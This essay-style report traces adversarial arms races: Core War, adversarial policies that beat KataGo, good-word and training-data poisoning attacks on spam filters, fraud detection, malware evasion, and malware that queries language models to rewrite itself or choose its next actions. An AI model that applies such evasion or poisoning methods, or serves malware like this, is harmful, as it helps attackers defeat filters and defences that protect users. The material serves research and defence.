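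In the second experiment, the set of opponents grew. Each of 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior, and in every round the search looked for a new warrior that did well against earlier winners. Kumar and colleagues varied how many of those winners took part, from only the latest to all of them, then tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written ones. The share that an average warrior could defeat or tie rose over the rounds, however many earlier winners were included. One warrior defeated 80.13% and defeated or tied 84.54%, but the researchers selected it as a good example, so its results aren't comparable to the 27.9% average for the specialists.

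The researchers counted every set of three warriors in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. They found 77% fewer of these cycles when warriors faced up to ten past winners than when they faced only the latest. Warriors that faced only the latest winner also became more general, so cycling and real improvement evidently happened together.

Warriors from separate runs also grew more alike in how well they did against each human-written opponent, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues largely did not expect this convergence, which is weak and appears only in the statistics of many runs. Change within a run slows partly because of the design, since each new opponent matters less as the list of opponents grows.

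The result against human-written warriors is better evidence of absolute skill than the hide-and-seek scores, because those warriors took no part in the co-evolution and did not change. It is less conclusive about what caused the gain, because late-round warriors had gone through more search as well as faced more opponents. A strict frozen-opponent test would have given the specialists the same amount of search. The experiment also did not test whether the warriors, or the method that produced them, had become better at anything except Core War.

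### KataGo's blind spot

The Go program KataGo learned by self-play and plays far above the level of most professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat that copy. A new adversary loses nearly every game to KataGo and so learns little, so the researchers started it against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo.

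Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It steered KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. This one let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late.

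Go programs measure their search in visits, roughly the number of positions they examine before a move. The new adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72%. Yet ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo, the amateurs and the adversary therefore form the same cycle as A, B and C in the table of invented payoffs, and the adversary's success is very little evidence of general skill at Go.

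The attack on KataGo also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. Perhaps KataGo never encountered the attack in training because it played against copies of itself, which were unlikely to use a strategy that loses to any competent player.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its training games from positions that showed the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's own design was to blame. Each repaired program lost to a newly trained adversary:

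| Repair | New adversary's win rate | Search by the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Training positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 visits |
| Same version, different adversary | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| Training positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 visits |
| Same program, different adversary | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 visits |

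The first of these adversaries used a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not legally recapture. The others all used some form of the ring attack.

Over the nine rounds, with a modest amount of search, the later versions of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the later adversaries usually beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. This pattern across rounds would indicate escalation rather than cycling. But although KataGo had improved against the adversaries in the series, its last version still lost 81% of its games to an adversary from outside it, which had needed less than 5% of the computing used for that version.

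The repairs did help. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the defenders needed little computing to learn to stop any fixed attack. Finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues think the balance favours attackers. They suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since changing the network did not remove the fault, but they could not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

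In July 2026 the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the second game by protecting his lead with ordinary, careful play, so the match is no evidence about the ring attack. In August the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing in a deliberately foolish and chaotic way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark was not a test, but it fits the finding that experts could reproduce several of the attacks on the repaired programs.

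### What games supply that most contests lack

These results come from settings with fixed rules, an exact score and easy repetition. The rules of Go stay the same while a program trains, so what it learned earlier still applies. What a spam filter has learned may stop working, because senders can move their sales pitch from the message to a website. Even in a simulator, the code determines the rules, and these can differ from what the designers intended.

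An exact score shows at once whether a learner has won. A spammer may never find out why a message failed to arrive, and a filter's owner may never hear that a legitimate message was blocked, so it is hard for either to tell which changes to keep.

The largest difference between simulated and real contests is probably the number of attempts they allow. The hide-and-seek agents learned to lock the ramps after 132 million games, played in 34 hours. A thief testing stolen cards against a bank can make far fewer attempts, and each one uses resources and may alert the bank. Attackers can avoid most of these problems if they can build a private copy of the target, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

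## Spam and payment-fraud filters

Spam senders could rarely copy their target as exactly as KataGo's attackers did, but they knew how the filters worked. The most popular statistical filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which was used in free programs such as SpamAssassin and SpamBayes and was closely related to Graham's design. It scores a message by the words in it, and a sender can easily add words.

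### How naive Bayes weighs words

A word found in 10% of past spam and 0.2% of past legitimate messages is 50 times as common in spam, so its likelihood ratio is 50. To score a new message, the filter starts with the odds that any message at all is spam and multiplies them by the ratio of each word:

odds of spam = (share of mail that is spam ÷ share that is legitimate) × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

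Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. If the message contains one word that is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and another that is 4 times as common, the odds rise to 200 to 1, or a 99.5% chance of spam. The sender then leaves the advertisement unchanged but adds two words that are each 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each added word divides the odds by 20, which brings them down to 1 to 2, so a filter that blocks anything above even odds lets the message through.

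The method is "naive" because it multiplies the ratios, which is correct only if words occur independently of one another within each class of mail. But a message that mentions refinancing probably mentions mortgages too, so the second word adds less evidence than the filter counts. The shortcut is fast and usually accurate, but it gives full weight to a word typical of legitimate mail even when that word is unrelated to the rest of the message.

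### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which the sender pays for each change to a message and earns a fixed amount if it gets through. A rational sender looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes no changes if that set would cost more than a delivered message is worth. In the example above, one added word leaves the odds at 10 to 1, which is still too high, so the cheapest disguise is two words.

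Their filter anticipates that choice. When it meets an innocent-looking message x′, it works out which spam messages the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x whose cheapest disguise is x′

Spam that the sender has no reason to alter, or can't alter without too much effort, keeps its original probability. Disguised spam is recognisable because the sender makes no more changes than necessary, so undoing any one of them makes the message look like spam again. In the example, removing either of the two innocent words returns the odds to 10 to 1.

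Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the sender could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481. The filter designed to account for such changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary one had blocked two. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the other filter missed 164.

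The false positives disappeared because the new filter was built on the assumption that any sender who could disguise spam would do so. It therefore classified messages that looked like plain spam as legitimate. The formula implies that a sender who went back to undisguised spam would get past it.

The researchers also let the two sides take turns, with a simplified sender who relearned the word scores after each round. The filter's results kept alternating between two values. Each round's scores came only from that round's mail, so innocent words the sender had just used began to look like spam. The sender then dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again. As in Core War, this cycling came from facing only the latest opponent.

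### Added words against real filters

Dalvi's sender knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, asked what a sender could do with less. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a method that sets the weights of all the words together so as to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

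| What the sender does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts, without testing | 112 | 149 |
| Sends about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Sends about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The guesses were words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

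The maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than the other filter on ordinary mail. But a sender who could test it needed to add fewer words to defeat it, because it gave some words very large weights. A provider that chose between the two filters by their accuracy on last month's mail would have picked the one that was easier to beat.

Lowd and Meek found that only frequent retraining worked against their attacks, which had got between 63% and almost 100% of previously blocked spam past two filters. After they retrained the filters on examples of the attack, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. But the experiment did not let the attackers adapt to the retrained filters, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that real filters would retrain faster than spammers found new words. Retraining also lets spammers corrupt a filter through its training data. The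 security researcher Blaine Nelson reported that an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes could make it unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words, so that the filter mistook legitimate mail for spam.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

In Dalvi's framework, the trouble with words is that senders can change them easily. Large mail providers therefore turned to evidence that is harder to change, above all the sender's own record.

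*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Gmail pooled spam data across its users around 2007. The system counted spam and legitimate mail from each internet address and domain, using both its own classifications and users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Mail from a source with a very bad record went straight to the spam folder. A provider can use the first complaints about a new kind of spam to protect everybody else, while someone filtering only their own mail, as Graham did, has to receive it before learning from it. But at the start of a campaign, if fewer than half of the recipients report a new message, most copies may enter the pooled training data as legitimate mail.

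A sender's record is useful only if the name attached to it is genuine. Two authentication systems help verify that name. SPF lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, but neither shows that anyone wants the message. Spammers soon adapted by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free mail services so that their messages would benefit from the services' reputations. Google avoided sorting users' spam folders by score because spammers regularly tested whether their messages arrived, and the order would have revealed how those messages scored.

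Authentication spread slowly. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the company began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. Since February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them and make unsubscribing easy. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejection of mail that breaks the rules.

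### Cutting off servers and banks

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* investigation. McColo's customers included the controllers of six major botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam on command. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60%, although no filter had improved that night. Others reported falls of between 5% and 90%, partly because some counted only the spam that got past blocklists.

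Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply there too, and customers received less of it, but in the same week some defences caught a smaller percentage of the spam that was sent. A check that rejected mail to non-existent addresses had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but stopped only about 50,000 afterwards. Blocklists of known spam sources also caught a smaller share, presumably because the botnets that had gone silent were the easiest senders to recognise.

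The effect did not last. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reported that spam volumes began to climb after two weeks and were back at their old level in four months.

Spammers could easily replace servers, so researchers looked for something harder to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They bought from the shops behind the links to trace the payments, and found that three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. A new web address could cost less than a dollar and hijacked computers were cheap to rent, but a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks by a bank willing to accept the risk.

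When card companies and brand owners began to act on this idea, the same group measured the results. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years, using their own purchases and a record of the brand owners' complaints. Most accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. Sellers then usually had to find a new bank, and could lose the money the old one had held as security, often more than a million dollars. One seller in the drug trade wrote on a forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Even so, sellers resumed taking payment after about four closures in five, almost as often as when an account closed without a complaint. The campaign against pirated software achieved more because it pursued every programme and each new account. Nearly all the programmes closed, and two survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

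Sellers responded by trying to detect and refuse the test purchases that brand owners had to make to find out which bank was involved. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors for illegal shops that used ordinary anti-fraud software for this, along with shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Some drug sellers also demanded a scan of the customer's identity card. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. The sellers faced the same trade-off between misses and false positives that limits every spam filter.

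### How much the filters did

Credit for clean inboxes is hard to divide between better filters and the loss of servers and profit, because filters also reduce profit. If a filter lets through one message in 1,000 instead of one in 100, a sender needs ten times as many messages to make the same sales. Volume still gives a rough indication. According to Google's *5 scams to watch out for this holiday season*, Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, more than 99.9% of the total. Senders still have the means to send, so filtering in the broad sense, including sender records, deserves most of the credit. The payment campaign probably had more effect on which goods were worth advertising by spam.

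Spam filters have since begun to use language models. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, wrote that a model trained on spam, phishing and malware blocked 20% more spam in Gmail than before. Wen does not say what the 20% is measured against. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 20% more of it, so the gain must apply to some narrower group of messages. Wen also reported that users complained of 35% fewer scams than in the previous holiday season. This is closer to a measured effect, but several new defences arrived that year and the figure does not separate their effects.

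Senders also have language models, and can use them for the neutral rewording that Graham foresaw. Such rewording makes the words of a message weaker evidence than they were, but it doesn't change the record of the account or server that sends it.

The balance between filters and spammers seems to have changed little. Gmail's catch rate is close to that of Graham's filter two decades earlier, though one man's mail is not really comparable to that of billions of users. Filters have almost certainly become more skilled in absolute terms, since they now use evidence that earlier ones did not have, but none of these studies made the comparisons across years that would prove it. Individual tricks, such as adding particular innocent words, look more like cycling than growth in skill.

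Botnets are the strongest example of growth in general ability. Levchenko and colleagues trace spammers' use of them largely to earlier defences, which had closed the open mail servers that spammers relied on and blocked known addresses. A botnet is a network of thousands of hijacked computers, and besides sending mail it can hide a website or overwhelm one with traffic. By 2011, botnet operators were commonly renting their networks out. Nobody who built a blocklist intended to encourage this, but the filters were one of the reasons botnets were worth building.

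### Why fraud is harder to learn from

Banks use similar classifiers to screen card payments, but they have worse data to learn from, partly because fraud is rare. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. In a million payments, it will catch 90 frauds and flag about 10,000 honest payments, or about 111 false alarms for every fraud caught. If half of all mail is spam, a spam filter with the same error rates would catch 90 spam messages for every false alarm. Fraud detectors therefore need very low false-positive rates to be usable. Their false alarms can also do more harm than a misfiled email, because they can lead to a declined card or a wrongful accusation of fraud.

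The labels also arrive late. A mail user can report spam within seconds, but a cardholder may not notice a theft until the next statement. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, points out that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded. Until they do, the bank's records show those payments as legitimate, and a system trained on recent data learns to treat them that way. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment would have been fraudulent.

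The data a classifier sees also change over time, which is known as drift. Honest customers buy phones, go on holiday and start to bank by app, so last year's normal behaviour is a poor template for this year's. Dalvi and colleagues warned that methods for tracking drift are not enough against an opponent, because they do not account for data that change in response to the classifier.

### Falcon and the spread of neural networks

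Card issuers were among the first large businesses to depend on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. In 1992 the San Diego company HNC launched Falcon, which used a neural network to score card payments for likely fraud and became one of the industry's standard systems. In 1994 Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly of Nestor, a competing firm, published *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, which described a system they had built for Mellon Bank. They trained it on past payments with known outcomes and tested it on all account activity in the following two months. It found roughly ten times as many defrauded accounts as rule-based procedures did, with one-twentieth of the false positives.

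Demand for security clearly helped to bring a learning method into wide use here, because it came from a customer that had a great deal of labelled data and could count its losses in money. It is less clear that the contest with thieves produced the ability. The standard way of training such networks had become popular in 1986 through research on learning in general. The thieves in Ghosh and Reilly's test had had no chance to adapt to the network, so the large gain came from replacing hand-written rules with a better method. Banks also adopted neural networks in the 1990s to read handwritten amounts on cheques, a job in which nobody was trying to fool them.

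### Losses for each pound spent

Total fraud losses tend to grow as people spend more, so the better measure is losses as a share of spending. UK Finance publishes this for cards issued in Britain. The last column below is calculated from its figures for fraud that banks prevented and fraud that succeeded:

| Year | Losses | Cards defrauded | Average loss | Loss per £100 spent | Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value |
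|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £618m | 1.82m | £339 | 8.4p | 61% |
| 2019 | £621m | 2.75m | £226 | 8.4p | 62% |
| 2022 | £556m | 2.73m | £204 | 6.0p | 64% |
| 2025 | £595m | 3.78m | £158 | 5.7p | 69% |

Earlier industry reports put the loss at about 12p per £100 in 2008, so the rate has roughly halved in 17 years, though not smoothly. The rate has fallen since 2016 mainly because card spending rose by about 42%, while losses fell by only 4% before adjusting for inflation. Thieves had to defraud twice as many cards to steal roughly the same sum.

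Some of this came from better detection. If banks had stopped only 61% of attempted fraud in 2025, as they did in 2016, losses would have been about £740 million. That estimate relies on the banks' own count of what they prevented, which may include several attempts on the same card. Other gains came from taking away tools that thieves relied on, as with spam. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and UK Finance credits the long decline to chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes.

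One-time passcodes, which a bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm a purchase, had a more mixed effect. The consumer group Which? reports that such checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Criminals learned to talk customers into revealing the codes, and cases of remote purchases with stolen card details reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. But the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132, which UK Finance attributes partly to the passcodes.

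The card figures leave out authorised fraud, the kind that has grown most, in which the thief persuades the account holder to send the money. Losses from it rose 37%, from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, and rose 19% in the last year alone. British banks have made progress against scams that divert a payment meant for somebody else, for example by checking whether the name matches the account. These scams' share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. But a name check doesn't help when the customer intends to pay the person running a fake investment, and losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams were all the highest on record. British losses from all payment fraud rose from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter.

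### Written messages and cloned voices

Experiments suggest that AI helps with this sort of persuasion. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing messages to 101 volunteers. An ordinary phishing message got 12% of its recipients to click on a link. Messages that a language model had researched and written for each recipient got 54%, the same as messages by human experts. Since the model doesn't use the experts' time, its main effect is to make it practical to try personalized deception on everybody. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

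The British figures don't show whether this has increased losses, because they classify fraud by how the payment took place and not by the tools used. The report's sponsors, which sell fraud detection, describe AI as making scams more convincing and easier to scale, but they do not measure how much it adds to losses. Cloned voices should be most useful for posing as a bank employee, a police officer, a relative or a company's boss. In 2025, losses from scams in which the thief posed as bank staff or police were the lowest since 2020, at £55.5 million, and so were those from other impersonation, at £36.9 million. Fraud in the name of a company's boss was at its lowest since 2021. Losses might have fallen further without cloning, and criminals may be using AI more in investment and romance scams, which did grow. But these figures show no sign, up to 2025, of a wave of losses caused by cloned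 voices.

In payment fraud, banks have gained some advantage over card thieves and lost some to criminals who deceive customers. Banks have probably become better at screening card payments in absolute terms, but a rising share of stopped attempts does not prove this, because it compares each year's detectors only with that year's thieves. The thieves' move from copying cards to deceiving people resembles a chase more than escalation, since confidence tricks are much older than payment cards. Both sides owe their clearest gains in general ability, neural networks in the 1990s and language models now, to research done for other purposes.

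## Malware and antivirus software

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. Malware authors have more room for disguise than spammers, whose advertisements must remain understandable to customers. Malware only has to run, and countless different programs can do the same job. Antivirus companies have therefore repeatedly had to change what their products look for.

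### From signatures to learned classifiers

The earliest common malware was the virus, a program that copies itself into other programs. Antivirus software searched files for signatures, sequences of machine instructions that appeared in every copy of one virus and, ideally, nowhere else. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a different key for each copy, as Nachenberg described in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997), so that only a short decryption routine stayed the same. Scanners could search for that routine, but a short signature is more likely to match a harmless program by chance.

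Polymorphic viruses removed this signature too. Each carried a mutation engine that wrote a new decryption routine for every copy. The engine generated only variants that worked, because random mutations like those of a phage would usually have broken the program. Some engines could generate billions of billions of billions of variants. Like a bacterium that relies on CRISPR, a signature scanner now had to match a target that kept changing.

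Researchers turned to rules of thumb, such as looking for patterns of instructions typical of one engine. These rules took skill to write, slowed the scanner down and sometimes flagged legitimate code as a virus. Scanners still use more general rules, such as treating a file as suspicious if its contents look almost random, as encrypted data does. However, compressed files look much the same.

A better method was to run the suspect program inside a simulated computer. An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread, so the scanner lets it run and then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature. Choosing how long to run the simulation is difficult. Nachenberg judged that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for users, while 15 instructions would miss viruses that start with instructions that do nothing. Malware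 writers generally respond by making their programs hide anything malicious until the test ends.

Behaviour monitoring avoids that time limit by watching programs on the real computer. For example, the ransomware program FunkSec disables Windows' built-in antivirus software and deletes backup copies of files, according to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Few legitimate programs do either, and rewriting the code does not hide these actions. Attackers can respond by using tools that the victim already trusts. In a break-in described in SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and took data out through legitimate cloud tools.

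Learned malware classifiers work like statistical spam filters. Developers train them on files labelled malicious or harmless, and attackers can try to lower a malicious file's score by adding harmless material to it.

The newer detectors work alongside the older ones. Unit 42 describes a malicious installer that posed as a recipe-finding app and reached more than 50 organisations. It initially passed checks of the file itself because it carried a genuine code-signing certificate. Two rules of thumb then marked it as suspicious, because its signer was uncommon in the organisation and its contents were almost random, and running it in isolation confirmed that it was malware. Antivirus software also keeps old signatures, so it can still detect an old virus that comes back unchanged.

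### Why detection cannot be perfect

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can classify every program correctly. He defined a virus as a program that can alter other programs so that they contain a copy of it, possibly a changed one. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure D can examine any program and always report correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program V that runs D on V itself.
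3. If D reports that V is a virus, V does nothing. If D reports that V is not a virus, V infects other programs.
4. In the first case V never infects anything, so D was wrong. In the second V is a virus, so D was wrong again.

Therefore, no such D can exist. Cohen extended the argument to detectors that watch behaviour. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only when given certain inputs, and no program can recognise all of those inputs in advance, just as none can recognise all viruses. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other questions that no program can always answer, including whether a file will unpack hidden code and run it.

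The proof rules out a detector that makes no errors, but sets no minimum error rate. In the first case the error is harmless, because D raises a false alarm about a program that then does nothing. A defender who accepts some errors can stop a test after a fixed time and block whatever still looks suspicious.

Cohen points out that for any virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any detector there is a virus that can evade it, so the proof does not establish a final victory for either side. Evasion can also have drawbacks, since a virus that spreads slowly enough to stay below an alarm threshold does less damage in the meantime. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

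Cohen's first virus took eight hours to write, and in each of five trials on a Unix system it gave him complete control in less than an hour. The system had no defences designed for viruses, so the trials show how exposed computers were in 1983 but don't show what the proof implies.

### Forty years of malware source code

In *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero measured how malware had grown. They gathered source code from sources including virus collections, online magazines and underground forums, and discarded anything fake or impossible to test. This left 456 samples from 428 families, dated 1975 to 2016. Viruses and early worms rarely exceeded 1,000 lines until the mid-1990s, but many samples from 2007 on had tens of thousands.

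The researchers fitted a trend to all the samples, in which the number of lines grew by about 11% a year and the number of files by about 14%. Over ten years, those rates multiply lines by 2.8 and files by 3.7, well short of the nearly tenfold increase per decade that the researchers describe. A tenfold increase would need about 26% a year. The largest programs of each period probably grew faster than the fitted trend.

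Calleja and colleagues also estimated the effort behind each sample with COCOMO, a standard formula for the cost of software projects. The estimates were about one person-month for most samples from the 1990s, 10 to 20 for those from the mid-2000s, and over 100 for a few later ones. I give these estimates little independent weight because the formula uses only the number of lines, so they repeat the finding about size in other units. The formula also counts copied code as new work. For instance, 22,709 lines of the Cairuh worm are a stored copy of another program.

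The researchers compared malware with nine well-known open-source programs. Some examples from both groups:

| Program | What it is | Year | Lines of source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simile | Virus | 2002 | 10,917 |
| Zeus | Banking trojan | 2007 | 61,752 |
| Dexter | Payment-terminal trojan | 2012 | 2,701 |
| Alina | Payment-terminal trojan | 2013 | 3,143 |
| SpyNet | Remote-control malware | 2014 | 179,682 |
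| Snort | Intrusion detector | 2016 | 46,526 |
| Bash | Command interpreter | 2016 | 160,890 |
| ClamAV | Antivirus program | 2016 | 714,085 |
| gcc | Compiler | 2015 | 6,378,290 |

The largest malware was about the size of a modest ordinary program, and ClamAV was four times as large as SpyNet. Malware was also similar to ordinary software in code quality.

*The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten, 2016) offers the best comparison for growth over time. It analysed 404 million lines of code and found that ordinary software systems typically grew by 21% a year, or 6.7-fold in a decade. Malware's fitted rate is about half that, although a true tenfold increase over a decade would put it slightly ahead.

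However, Hatton and colleagues followed individual systems of at least 50,000 lines as their developers extended them, while Calleja and colleagues compared different programs from different years. The malware samples also shifted from simple viruses to botnets, which need more code. On this evidence, malware may have kept pace with ordinary software, but there is no good reason to think it grew faster.

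Calleja and colleagues attribute the growth to more complex operating systems, which gave malware more to work with, and to better programming tools, which helped everybody. Evading antivirus software also added some code, but it was not clearly the main cause. The researchers sorted 200 passages of code that different samples had in common. Only 17 served to obstruct analysis or antivirus software, but these were by far the longest on average. The collection probably underrepresents the most advanced malware, because the tools used in targeted attacks rarely become public.

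### Cheap repackaging

Contests don't always select for sophistication, and the most elaborate disguises for malware did not take over. In 2002 the viruses Simile and Metaph0r shared a metamorphic engine of more than 10,900 lines, which rewrote the body of the virus instead of encrypting it. Running such a virus in isolation therefore doesn't reveal a constant body to search for. But Dexter and Alina, which stole from shops a decade later, were less than a third the size of Simile.

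Many later malware programs changed their appearance with a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine to unpack it. Repacking the same program can produce a file with a new signature, and malware writers don't have to write the packer themselves. Calleja and colleagues cite research that sorted 23.9 million malware samples into 17,700 families, an average of about 1,350 files per family. They attribute the large number of files per family mainly to polymorphism and other methods of disguise.

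The economic explanation is that malware writers put only as much effort into disguise as they need to make money. The best evidence on effort comes from Nachenberg, who reports that an elaborate mutation engine often took weeks or months to write. Updating a scanner to detect a new polymorphic virus took days or months before scanners could run programs in isolation, and minutes or hours afterwards, so an elaborate engine delayed detection for much less time. The fake recipe app also suggests that plain methods can still reach many victims. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that five malware families in its top ten for the first half of 2025 were still there a year later, which would be surprising if only new inventions could survive.

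All this evidence is indirect, because it shows what malware writers did, not why. Effort alone doesn't explain Simile, which appeared five years after Nachenberg reported that such work was no longer worthwhile. A change of motive may explain both Simile and the other evidence. Groups of virus writers used to publish their code in online magazines, where ingenuity presumably earned respect, but by the 2010s malware had become a profitable industry.

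Repackaging also makes the number of samples a poor measure of ability. If a packer produces a million versions of one program, the count rises by a million, but the program can do nothing new. Published totals also vary widely. Calleja and colleagues quote the antivirus company Symantec as finding 317 million new samples in 2014, and its competitor Panda Security as finding 84 million in 2015. Malware is unlikely to have become that much rarer in a year. Such totals depend on what each company collects and how it counts, and both companies sell protection against malware, so they may benefit from reporting high numbers.

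### Malware that calls language models

Language models could make it easy to disguise malware elaborately, because they can rewrite a program without anyone having to build an engine to do it. PROMPTFLUX, one of five malware families described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), seems to have been an attempt at this. One version prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. However, the author had disabled its self-update function, and the program could not yet break into a device or network.

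Attackers had already used three of the five families in real operations. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported it in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG. The malware queried Qwen, a publicly available coding model, for Windows commands that would collect documents and information about the computer, then ran them unchecked. Google Threat Intelligence Group had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

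PROMPTSTEAL is weak evidence of new ability, because an author could have written the commands it gets from Qwen into the malware beforehand. Generating those commands isn't an unplanned capability either, since Qwen's makers built the model to write code, although they presumably did not intend this use.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write the code that downloads its next component, then runs that code without saving it to disk. HONESTCUE was probably still a trial by one person or a small group. The report also found that state-backed hackers had not achieved any breakthrough with AI.

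The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY, malware that infects Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes needed to reach a given goal. This is better evidence of new ability, because the malware can respond to screens that its author did not anticipate. The same edition covers LONGSTREAM, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. To disguise its purpose, it includes a large amount of harmless code, apparently written by a language model, such as 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. Spammers add innocent words to their messages for the same reason.

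The malware CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's security researchers analysed in September 2026, has four commercial models vote on its next step. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, explains that the models can choose only to steal data, inject code into another program or keep the malware running. This fixed menu limits what they can add. The attacker benefits because the malware no longer needs instructions from a server that defenders can find and block, but it now depends on AI companies, which can close the accounts it uses, as Google did with PROMPTSPY.

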